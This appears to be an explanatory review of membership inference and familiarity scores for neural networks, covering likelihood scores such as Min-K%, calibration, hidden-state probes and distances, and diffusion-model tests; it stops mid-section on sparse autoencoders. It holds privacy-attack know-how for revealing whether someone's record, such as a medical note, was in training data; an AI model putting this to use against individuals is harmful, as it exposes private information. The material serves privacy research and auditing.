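# Measuring how familiar an input is to a neural network from its internal representations, and what this reveals about training data

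## What does it mean for an input to be familiar to a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network batches of examples and, after each one, shifts the weights slightly to improve the outputs for those examples. A large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, is trained on text to predict the next piece of a passage from the pieces before it. Because training adjusts the weights to suit particular examples, a trained network may respond a little differently to those examples and similar inputs than to other inputs. A familiarity score condenses that difference into one number, meant to be higher the more an input resembles the training data.

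Interest in such scores is mostly practical. Developers seldom disclose what their language models trained on, and Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* that this data could include copyrighted books, personal information, and questions from public tests that others later use to grade the models. Sometimes the fact that a record is in the data is itself private. In *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model trained on the health records of cancer patients, where showing that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

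### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vector a layer computes for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer. Hidden states in working models have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

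Suppose a token's hidden state is (3, 1), and we choose a direction in the same space, such as the vector (0.8, 0.6). The dot product multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, giving 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0, which is the token's position along the direction. A second token with hidden state (1, −2) has position 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. If texts from the training data tended to have positions near 3 and other texts near 0, the position alone would be a usable familiarity score. A score can also use the length of a hidden state (√(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, for the first token) or the distance between hidden states (about 3.6 for these two).

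A useful direction may not exist. Researchers who look for one usually start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode interpretable properties, such as the sentiment of a sentence, as directions in this space. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) uses this hypothesis to search for directions that separate names a model has facts about from names it does not.

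### The exact record, similar material, the known name

An input can be familiar to a model because the model trained on that exact record, because it trained on similar text, or because it can recall facts about the subject. A language model whose training ended a year ago cannot have trained on a newspaper article from last week about the basketball player Michael Jordan. But it has almost certainly trained on similar text, since sports reporting is plentiful and repeats its phrases, and it can recall a good deal about Jordan. If a web page about a player in some amateur league appeared once in the training data, the model has trained on that exact record and on much similar prose, but it may be unable to state one correct fact about the player.

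A score can respond to any of these, and each needs a different test. Ferrando and colleagues tested for known names by prompting Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google, for facts about players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. This definition doesn't depend on any particular training record. Their examples of unrecognised names include "Michael Joordan", one letter away from Michael Jordan.

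It is hard to distinguish a text that a model was trained on from one that only resembles its training data, because texts share so many words and phrases. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) took held-out passages from the Pile, a large public training corpus, and measured what share of their seven-word runs also occur in the portion used for training. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for biomedical papers and 76.9% for computer code, so a model has often seen parts of a passage that was held out of its training data. Duan and colleagues also altered a tiny fraction of the tokens in passages that were in the training data. Existing tests classified the altered passages as unseen, often more confidently than passages that really were unseen. Whether that is an error depends on the purpose of the test. If the purpose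 is to detect leaked medical notes, for example, a note with one comma changed should still count as seen.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, deal with this by making the tolerance explicit. They fix a length, a measure of how dissimilar two sequences are, and a tolerance ε, and call a text a member if the training data contain any sequence within ε of it. Setting ε to zero gives exact membership. Even exact membership doesn't reflect how many copies of a text the training data contain, so two models can be trained on the same text to different degrees. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted copies of individual sentences in the published training corpora of two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in OLMo-2's corpus and about ten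 times in Pythia's.

### Membership inference and how to grade it

Membership inference is the task of deciding, from a trained model, whether a given record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger draws a training set from some population of records, trains a model on it, and flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set (a member) or a fresh record from the same population (a non-member). A second player receives the record, examines the model and guesses which it was. In practice, the second player computes a score and guesses "member" whenever the score passes a threshold. Because members and non-members come from the same population, the second player can tell them apart only by the effects of training.

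How good the guess can be depends on what the player may examine. With white-box access, the player sees the weights and hidden states. With grey-box access, the player sees the probabilities the model gives to tokens, or some of the training settings, but not the weights or hidden states. With black-box access, the player sees only what the model returns to an ordinary user. Papers use these names inconsistently. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) and, later, Shi and colleagues apply "black-box" to a setting in which the attacker can see token probabilities. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the same setting grey-box, which is more useful now that many people use models through a chat window that doesn't show probabilities.

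Two metrics measure how well a score separates members from non-members. The first is the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two non-members score 0.7 and 0.2. The member scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.67. The second metric is the true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR). For example, the TPR at 1% FPR is the share of members that score above a threshold that only 1% of non-members exceed.

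A method's average accuracy can hide its failure to detect members of the training set at a low false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members wrongly flagged as members. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and guessed membership from the loss, which is low when the model's prediction is good. About 60% of the guesses were right, compared with 50% expected by chance. Yet at an FPR of 0.1%, the method detected no members. Even among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. It could reliably identify only non-members, since the pictures with the highest loss were all non-members. This makes it nearly useless to someone who wants to accuse a company of using their data.

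### Scores built from token probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the tokens that really came next, so a text from the training data should, other things being equal, get higher probabilities than a comparable text from elsewhere. Likelihood-based scores all build on this. The simplest is the average loss, where N is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of the i-th token given those before it:

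loss(x) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A text of five tokens might have log-probabilities of −0.2, −0.5, −1.0, −4.0 and −6.0, which means the model gave the first token a probability of about 82% and the last about 0.25%. The five values average −2.34, so the loss is 2.34. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or about 10.4 here. This means that on average the model did as well as if it had been choosing among about ten equally likely tokens. A low loss or perplexity is treated as a sign that the text was in the training data.

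*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* introduced a correction that needs no second neural network. It compares the model's perplexity with the size of the text after compression by zlib, a common compression program. Later work usually puts the loss on top:

zlib score(x) = loss(x) / zlib(x)

Again, a lower score means the input is more familiar. For example, two passages of equal length might both have a loss of 1.0, but one repeats itself and compresses to 40 bytes while the other compresses to 250. Dividing loss by compressed size gives scores of 0.025 and 0.004. The second passage looks more like training data because repetition doesn't explain its low loss.

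Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, ignores most of the text. Their hypothesis was that an unseen text is likely to contain a few words the model gives very low probabilities, and that a text from the training data is less likely to contain them. So the score averages the log-probabilities of only the k% least probable tokens:

Min-K%(x) = average of log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the k% of tokens with the lowest values

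Here higher means more familiar. In the five-token example, Min-40% averages the two lowest values, −4.0 and −6.0, and gives −5.0. A second text whose tokens all had a log-probability of −2.34 would have exactly the same loss, but its Min-40% would be −2.34, and Min-K% would rate it as much more familiar. (Shi and colleagues settled on k = 20 after trying several values.)

A low probability can mean two things, however. The token may be odd, or the position may be one where many continuations are plausible and none can have a high probability. Min-K%++, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, separates these by comparing the actual token with the model's whole list of candidates at that position:

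token score = (log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean log-probability of a next token drawn from the model's own distribution, and σ is the standard deviation. The final score averages the lowest k% of these token scores. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vocabulary of ten tokens and two positions at which the actual token gets a probability of 0.2. Let the other nine tokens share the remainder equally at the first position. Then 0.2 is the peak of the distribution, and the token score comes to +2.0. At the second position let one rival have 0.7 and the other eight share the last 0.1, and the score is about −0.5. Min-K% cannot tell the two apart.

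Min-K% is best seen as the origin of a family. In its first tests it reached an average AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for plain loss, on WikiMIA, a benchmark that takes its members from old Wikipedia pages and its non-members from recent ones. Newer members of the family have since overtaken it. One is ETD, from Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*. For each token, ETD takes the loss and subtracts half the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates, then averages over tokens at their first appearance in the text. This is a close relative of Min-K%++, since μ is simply the entropy with a minus sign. Ke and colleagues ran the scores side by side on five models:

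| Score | Average AUC on WikiMIA | Average TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.645 | 12.2% |
| zlib | 0.661 | 18.2% |
| Min-K% | 0.676 | 17.0% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.677 | 15.7% |
| ETD | 0.696 | 22.0% |

The ranking depends on the metric, since zlib has a lower AUC than both Min-K% scores but identifies more members at a strict threshold. At this threshold, ETD would flag mostly non-members when members are rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts were in the training data, it would flag 22 of the members and 495 of the non-members. WikiMIA is also a relatively easy test. When Duan and colleagues drew both members and non-members from the Pile itself, the average loss had an AUC of 0.513 on their largest model, and Min-K% had 0.521.

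### Why easy text looks familiar

A model can predict a text well without having trained on it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* generated 200,000 samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and inspected those with the lowest perplexity. Many were repetitive strings such as "I love you. I love you…", which any competent predictor can continue after a few repetitions without having memorised them. Others, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, were so common that finding them in the training data would be uninformative. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that likelihood-based scores vary with word frequency, which makes them unreliable for short texts and texts with rare words.

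The usual remedy is calibration. Instead of asking whether the model predicts a record well, one asks whether it predicts the record better than other models do. Watson and colleagues write this as a subtraction:

calibrated score(x) = score of x under the target model − average score of x under reference models

The reference models train on data from the same population, but not on the target's own training set. Using the negative loss as the score, so that higher means more familiar, the five-token text scores −2.34 under the target model. If the reference models give it −2.30 on average, subtracting their average score leaves a calibrated score of −0.04, which is no evidence of membership. If they give it −3.50, the calibrated score is +1.16, so the text is unusually easy for the target model in particular. In experiments by Watson and colleagues, calibration raised the AUC of the loss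 from 0.676 to 0.731 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.542 to 0.648 on a set of credit records, but slightly lowered an already high AUC on CIFAR-100, a harder image dataset. Likelihood-ratio attacks develop the same idea by training many reference models.

A good reference model is hard to find for large language models. Shi and colleagues point out that outsiders usually have no access to the training distribution, and that training a second model of that size would cost too much. An existing model can be used instead, but it has often trained on the candidate text too, because developers collect text from the same web. Subtracting its score then removes some of the signal along with the noise. Duan and colleagues tried a range of reference models, and the best reached an AUC of only 0.558 on the Pile.

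One can also calibrate by comparing texts instead of models. Cooper and colleagues run the same procedure on training passages and on comparable passages from outside the training data, and treat the second result as what predictability alone can produce. They gave OLMo 2 32B the opening of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for about 7.5% of the training passages and at roughly 24% of that rate for the outside passages, so predictability alone can explain about a quarter of the exact matches on training passages.

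Fame is the hardest source of easiness to control for. Nik Khah found that the loss of a small OLMo-2 model separated ordinary mid-book sentences from near-copies with one word changed at an AUC of 0.60, and that this figure did not rise as the number of copies in the training data went from one to several hundred. For famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUC was 0.83. That result rests on twelve sentences, and because famous lines are very common in both OLMo-2's and Pythia's training data, the effects of exposure and fame cannot be separated. For sentences whose number of copies differs between the two corpora, Nik Khah compared the losses of an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model of similar size to test whether the one trained on more copies also had the lower loss. Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation was −0.08, which is in the expected direction but accounts for less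 than 1% of the variation.

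## How does the geometry of hidden states yield a familiarity score?

A language model uses a single layer of weights to compute token probabilities from the last hidden state at each position. This layer is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how training on one example changes the predictions for another. The change depends on the dot product of the two examples' hidden states, so positions, distances and lengths in this space can carry information about the training data.

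### What one training step changes

Let h be the hidden state and W a table of weights with one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying them gives each token a raw score called a logit, z = Wh. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so that pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If the token that really comes next is y, the loss at this position is −log p_y. The derivative of that loss with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where e_y is a vector with 1 in the place of token y and 0 everywhere else. Each logit is the dot product of h with one row of W, so the derivative with respect to W is (p − e_y)hᵀ. Gradient descent moves the weights against this derivative, scaled by a small learning rate η:

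W_new = W + η (e_y − p) hᵀ

Now consider any other input, with hidden state h′. Its logits were Wh′ and are now W_new h′, which is a change of

Δz(h′) = η (h · h′) (e_y − p)

The last factor, the prediction gap, is positive for the correct token and negative for the others. The dot product determines how much of the correction reaches h′.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first is correct. The gap is then (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). The hidden state (3, 1) from the earlier example has a dot product of 10 with itself. With a learning rate of 0.1, its logits therefore change by the full gap, and the probability of the correct token rises from 20% to about 46%. The logits of a neighbour at (2.8, 1.2), whose dot product with (3, 1) is 9.6, change by 96% as much. The change is a tenth as large for the state (1, −2) and zero for a perpendicular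 state such as (−1, 3).

Training on a record therefore raises its neighbours' familiarity nearly as much as its own. This is the main difficulty in using geometry to detect whether an exact record was in the training data.

The step above does not change any hidden state, because h comes from the layers below W. If a developer freezes those layers and trains only W on a new text, the text's token probabilities change but its hidden states do not, so no score computed from the hidden states alone can detect the training. Hidden states move only when the lower layers train too. The derivative of the loss with respect to h is Wᵀ(p − e_y), so training pushes h towards the correct token's row of W and away from the average of all rows, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The push weakens as the prediction improves. All inputs pass through the same lower layers, so the hidden states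 of similar inputs tend to move as well.

A related formula holds approximately for a whole network. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the effect of training on an example x with label y into three factors:

Δ log p(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the prediction gap with its sign reversed, p − e_y. K measures how similarly the logits of the two inputs respond to small changes in the weights. A adjusts for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. If only W is trained, K reduces to h · h′ for every token, and the formula for the output layer follows. The decomposition comes from *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), by Ren, Guo and Sutherland, who point out that K can change during training, so two inputs that hardly affect each other at first may affect each other more later. Applying the formula to whole texts is more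 complicated. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study the fine-tuning of language models, but only for the first token of each answer.

### When a single record stands out

A score can separate an exact record from its neighbours only if those neighbours are few or far away. In *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024) prove that under such conditions the output of a small two-layer network reveals its training points. The network sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its single output. Its hidden layer consists of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged.

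The proof assumes that training has run until the network classifies every training point correctly and its weights satisfy the conditions for a stationary point of a maximum-margin problem. That problem is to find the smallest weights for which every training output has the right sign and at least a fixed size. The margin, m, is the smallest output size over the training points. The proof also assumes that the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. For n training points in d dimensions, n times the dot product of two random inputs must be small compared with d, and the squared length of each input must be at least of order d.

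Under these assumptions, Smorodinsky and colleagues show that, with high probability,

|output| = m for every training point, and |output| = O(n · m · δ / Δ) for a fresh point,

where δ is the largest dot product between two different training points and Δ is the smallest squared length. The second quantity becomes negligible next to m as d grows. The reason is close to the one behind the gradient step. The output at a point x is a weighted combination of the dot products of x with the training points. If x is itself a training point, one of those terms is its own squared length, which is large. A fresh point has only small terms.

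An attacker can run this test by querying the model, without seeing its weights. An attacker who doesn't know the margin can read it from the largest output in a small group of candidates, provided the group contains at least one training point. Smorodinsky and colleagues tried the test outside the conditions of the proof, with 20 training points and a hidden layer of 10,000 units. The theory suggests the test would need about 400 dimensions, but nearly all fresh points fell below the margin at 100 dimensions, and about 80% did at 20 dimensions.

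Language models are far outside this regime. If the inputs lie on a sphere, the proof requires the number of training examples, n, to grow more slowly than √d / log d, and for 4,096 dimensions √d is 64. Language models train on trillions of tokens, and their texts overlap heavily, as Duan and colleagues found. The theorem shows that training can put members at a characteristic output value, but it gives no reason to expect this in a model whose training examples are packed closely together.

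Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, reach a similar condition by a different route. They ask how much the published average of n records reveals about whether a particular record z is among them. Let μⱼ and σⱼ be the mean and standard deviation of entry j in the population. For large n and d, the answer depends on one number:

leakage score = (1/n) · Σⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²

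The sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the record from the population mean, which is the ordinary squared distance after dividing each axis by its standard deviation. Unusual records leak more because they shift the average more. If members and non-members are equally common, the best possible attacker is right with probability Φ(√(leakage score) / 2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

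A typical record has a leakage score of d/n. In the simulations by Azize and Basu, d was 5,000 and n was 1,000, which gives a score of 5. The formulas imply an accuracy of 87% and a TPR of 46% at 1% FPR. With 100,000 records instead of 1,000, accuracy falls to about 54% and the TPR to under 2%. The analysis assumes that the entries of a record are independent and that the attacker knows the population's means and variances. The analysis also applies to training, because each gradient step uses the average gradient over a batch, but the attacker would have to see the individual steps.

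Azize and Basu also work out what happens if the attacker tests for the wrong record. Suppose the data contain a record with a leakage score of 5, and the attacker tests for a different record that is just as unusual and lies in nearly the same direction from the mean (a cosine of 0.9 after rescaling the axes). By their formula, the attacker still detects the real record's presence with 84% accuracy, compared with 87% when testing for the right record. The test would therefore often flag a record that isn't in the data if a similar one is.

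### Scores built from labelled examples

The geometric scores differ in the examples they need:

| Score | Examples needed to build it |
|---|---|
| Difference-of-means direction, whitened direction, logistic probe | Labelled members and non-members |
| Mahalanobis distance | Members only, often sorted by class |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | A stored collection of members |
| Vector length, spread of activation | None, though labels help in choosing a layer |

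The difference-of-means direction takes the least work. Average the hidden states of the known members to get μ₁ and those of the known non-members to get μ₀, then use the line between the two averages as the direction:

w = μ₁ − μ₀, score(h) = w · h

This gives most weight to the axes on which the two averages differ most. It ignores how much the hidden states vary along each axis, and a large gap is of little use if the variation is larger still. The whitened direction corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance along each axis and the correlations between axes:

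w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), score(h) = w · h

Suppose hidden states have two entries, and the mean for members minus the mean for non-members is (1, 1). In both groups, the entries are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25. If we score each input by the dot product of its hidden state with (1, 1), the group means are 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 apart. The score's variance is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, so its standard deviation is about 2.06. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUC is Φ(gap between means / (√2 × standard deviation)) = Φ(0.69), or about 0.75.

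The whitened direction is (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4). The means are 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 apart along it, and the variance is 0.25² × 4 + 4² × 0.25 = 4.25, the same as for the plain difference. The AUC is therefore Φ(1.46), or about 0.93, and the TPR at 1% FPR rises from about 9% to about 40%. The second axis alone gives an AUC of 0.92, so most of the gain comes from giving less weight to the noisy first axis, which the plain difference weights the same as the second.

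For normally distributed groups with the same covariance, no direction separates them better than the whitened one. The best test that Azize and Basu found for a published average has the same structure. It divides each axis by its variance, then takes the dot product of the record with the shift in the average. If all the variances are equal, dividing by them does not change how the test ranks records.

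The weakness of whitening is that Σ must be estimated from data. A hidden state with 4,096 entries has a covariance matrix with more than eight million distinct values, and if there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a constant to the estimated variances before inverting the matrix. The larger the constant, the closer the result is to the plain difference of means.

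A logistic probe avoids estimating the covariance and fits the direction itself, along with an offset b:

P(member | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b so that the probe assigns high probability to the true labels of the labelled examples, usually with a penalty on large weights. If the groups are normally distributed with equal covariance, an unpenalised probe converges on the whitened direction as the number of examples grows. The probe can also do well when those assumptions fail, because it fits the boundary between the groups rather than their distributions.

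When hidden states have thousands of dimensions, a probe can perfectly separate a small set of examples however they are labelled, so it needs testing on examples it was not fitted to. Choosing the best of many layers can still inflate the test result. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured this inflation on four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model. The probes had to distinguish 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones, using hidden states of 1,536 to 4,096 entries. Brzezinka shuffled the labels a thousand times and repeated the whole procedure each time, including the choice of layer. In 5% of the shuffles, the best layer reached an AUC of at least 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. The real labels gave 0.99 to 1.00, so layer selection is very unlikely to explain the result, but an AUC of 0.70 in the same setting would not be convincing evidence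 of a signal.

### Scores built from distance

Labelled non-members can be hard to obtain, and distance scores do without them. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, describe the usual method for image classifiers. It fits one mean μₖ to the hidden states of each training class k and a single covariance matrix to all of them, then measures the distance to the nearest mean:

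D²(h) = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ), score(h) = −D²(h)

With the variances from the previous example and a class mean at the origin, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16. The first point is within the normal spread of the class, while the second is four standard deviations from the mean.

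In the analysis by Azize and Basu, a large Mahalanobis distance makes a record easier to detect if it was in the training data, whereas in a familiarity score the same distance counts as evidence that the record is unlike that data. An odd medical record could therefore be the easiest to identify as a training member, even though its Mahalanobis score is that of an unfamiliar input. Because the score measures resemblance to the training data as a whole, it is better suited to finding new kinds of input than to inferring membership.

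Nearest-neighbour distance drops the assumption that each class forms one compact cloud. *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision* (2019) stores the embeddings h₁ … hₙ of all training examples and measures how far a new embedding is from the closest:

NN(h) = minᵢ ‖h − hᵢ‖, score(h) = −NN(h)

A record in the store has a distance of zero, but we learn nothing about the model from this, since whoever holds the store could have looked the record up. The score is useful for deciding whether a new input resembles known training data, but of little use for finding out what the training data were.

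### Scores that need no examples

The simplest geometric score is the length of the hidden state, ‖h‖. Training gives a reason to expect longer vectors for familiar inputs. A logit is the dot product of h with a row of W, so it grows with the length of h if the angle between them stays the same. To bring the probability of the correct answer close to 1, training has to raise its logit well above the rest, and lengthening h in the right direction is one way to do that. (Limiting the length is accordingly one possible privacy defence.)

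Dietterich and Guyer collected evidence for this pattern in image classifiers. In one experiment they cite, a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes produced much shorter vectors for pictures of the four classes it had never seen. They repeated this split with their own network and counted the hidden-state entries above 1. Pictures from known classes averaged about ten such entries, and pictures from new classes averaged about six. In their plots, training has pulled the known classes away from the centre of the space into separate clusters, and the new classes mostly occupy the centre.

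Spread of activation measures how evenly a vector's activity is distributed over its entries, and ignores its overall length. Brzezinka computed it for activations inside each layer, which have more entries than the hidden state. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

and two measures follow from the shares:

IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ², S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

IPR stands for inverse participation ratio, a statistic from physics, and S is the entropy of the shares. A high IPR and a low entropy both indicate that a few neurons carry most of the activity. Four neurons with activations (2, 2, 2, 2) have an IPR of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39, while activations of (3, 1, 1, 1) give 0.58 and 0.84. The reciprocal of the IPR is the effective number of active neurons, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. Multiplying all the activations by ten changes none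 of these values.

Brzezinka started from the idea that recalling a known fact might produce a compact pattern of activity, while making something up might produce a more diffuse one. The better of the two measures separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.946 to 0.984, only slightly below the probe. This result concerns known names and doesn't show that the model trained on any particular record.

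Although the formulas require no labels, Brzezinka used labels to choose the best layer and the better measure for each model. The reported AUC is the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, so labels also determined whether higher or lower scores indicated familiarity. When Brzezinka chose the layer and measure on half of the names and tested on the other half, the AUC was still 0.93 to 0.97. Someone with no labelled names would have to guess these settings.

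A few neurons in language models have enormous activations regardless of the input, and they can dominate both measures. Brzezinka therefore capped activations at the 99th percentile. On the smallest model, the entropy at layer 22 then had an AUC of about 0.94. The same layer's AUC was 0.51 with a cap at the 95th percentile and 0.73 with no cap. Under every setting, though, the best layer for entropy had an AUC between 0.89 and 0.94. So the signal seems to be real, but the layer where it is strongest depends on the cap.

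### Choosing axes in latent diffusion models

The whitening example showed that weighting all axes equally can let a noisy axis obscure an informative one. Image generators let us test this on real models. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, has two parts. An autoencoder compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and can decode the code back into a picture. A second network, the diffusion model, learns to remove artificial noise from latent codes, which lets it generate new codes from pure noise.

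Membership tests for these models usually compute a vector with one entry per latent dimension and take its length as the score. SimA, one of the simplest, feeds the unaltered latent code to the diffusion model and measures the length of the noise it predicts. Every dimension counts equally. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, suspected that the diffusion model memorises some dimensions more than others. They ranked the dimensions by how strongly each affects the decoded picture x when its value zᵢ changes slightly:

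influence of dimension i = ‖∂x / ∂zᵢ‖²

For each picture, they then dropped the 40% of dimensions with the least influence and computed the length from the rest. As a control, they also dropped 40% at random. Rao and colleagues trained the diffusion part of the first three models in the table from scratch and fine-tuned the last three, which are versions of Stable Diffusion. Each cell gives SimA's AUC and its TPR at 1% FPR.

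| Training pictures | All dimensions | Random 40% dropped | Least influential 40% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.891 / 19.9% | 0.864 / 15.9% | 0.913 / 24.6% |
| CelebA | 0.847 / 11.1% | 0.831 / 10.2% | 0.882 / 17.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.696 / 3.9% | 0.693 / 4.2% | 0.726 / 7.8% |
| Pokémon | 0.935 / 20.4% | 0.934 / 18.0% | 0.948 / 52.0% |
| MS-COCO | 0.937 / 29.8% | 0.936 / 28.1% | 0.969 / 49.4% |
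| Flickr | 0.700 / 2.6% | 0.699 / 2.8% | 0.736 / 3.5% |

The gains in AUC are modest, but detection at a strict threshold can improve greatly. On the Pokémon pictures, the test detected more than half of the members, up from a fifth. Three other membership tests also improved on all six datasets. Dropping dimensions at random did not raise the AUC, so the benefit comes from the choice of which dimensions to drop.

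Choosing axes this way needs no labelled members, because the influence depends only on the decoder. The result is surprising because the decoder takes no part in training the diffusion model. Rao and colleagues suggest that influential dimensions carry more detail specific to each picture, which gives the diffusion model more to memorise. The experiments support the ranking more firmly than they support this explanation. All of them used pictures. The results are also the best over a range of noise levels, so an attacker who had to fix the level in advance might do somewhat worse.

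### Missing familiar features or detected novelty

A low familiarity score could arise because the network has detected something new in the input, or because it has failed to find the things it normally finds. Dietterich and Guyer argue for the second explanation in the case of image classifiers, and call it the familiarity hypothesis. They start from the maximum logit, a score that does about as well as much more elaborate methods at spotting pictures of objects from classes outside the training set:

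score(h) = maxₖ wₖ · h

Here wₖ is the row of output weights for class k. Each entry of h records whether some pattern is present in the picture. A picture of an unknown object contains fewer of the patterns that count in favour of any known class, so all the logits stay low. On this account, this would happen even if the network had no representation of the new object.

To test this, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains. They blurred the object, but not the background, in each test picture to find out which entries of the hidden state respond to the object. Then they examined pictures from seven new classes. For the picture with the lowest maximum logit, about 83% of the drop came from reduced activity in entries that normally respond to the object and raise the logit. Entries that respond to an object and lower the logit contributed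 under 2%, though they might have contributed more if the network had been detecting novelty directly. Over all 857 pictures from new classes, reduced activity in the entries that normally raise the logit accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

The hypothesis also led to three predictions, which Dietterich and Guyer tested. First, the maximum logit should beat Mahalanobis distance, because it depends only on the features that matter for each class. It did on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, its AUC was 0.883, compared with 0.597 for Mahalanobis distance. Second, hiding a known object should make it look new. When they blurred the known objects, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Third, training on extra classes should help, because it creates more specific features. Adding 80 classes to a ten-class classifier raised the AUC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score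 still used only the ten original logits.

These results all fit the hypothesis, but some support it more than others. Training on more classes would probably help under other explanations too. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which classifiers that were more accurate on known classes were also better at spotting new ones. The breakdown of the logit is more specific evidence, but the maximum logit measures only evidence for known classes. A signal of novelty could exist elsewhere in the hidden state without affecting it. The poor results of Mahalanobis distance, which uses the whole hidden state, are evidence against such a signal, but they don't rule it out, because a distance over hundreds of axes can obscure a signal that lies along one of them.

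Failures of familiarity scores provide further evidence. If a picture contains both a known and an unknown object, Dietterich and Guyer expect the known one to keep the score high and hide the unknown one. New classes that closely resemble known ones cause a similar problem, because the classifier confidently assigns them to known classes. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that small, deliberate changes to a picture could easily make it look familiar. Enevoldsen and colleagues confirmed this by altering only the pictures from new classes, which lowered the AUC of the maximum logit from 0.83 to as low as 0.01. At that point, almost every new picture looked more familiar than the known ones.

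Dietterich and Guyer suspect that the limitation is inherent in learning features from data that lack the new classes. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) accepts their diagnosis and reports that methods based only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies that consist of new ones. But it aims to fix this by adding features that capture what the original network does not represent.

The familiarity hypothesis can accommodate an apparent counterexample from language models. Ferrando and colleagues found directions that are active for names a model does not know, which looks like a positive signal of novelty. However, Dietterich and Guyer describe how a ReLU network can build an entry that is active by default and that familiar patterns switch off. Such an entry would respond strongly to any unknown name, but only because familiar patterns are missing.

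## Do language models have internal directions for names they know?

The directions that Ferrando and colleagues found for unknown names have a counterpart that is active for known ones. They found both with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that describes each hidden state x as a much longer list of numbers a(x), most of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from the list:

a(x) = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc), x ≈ a(x) W_dec + b_dec

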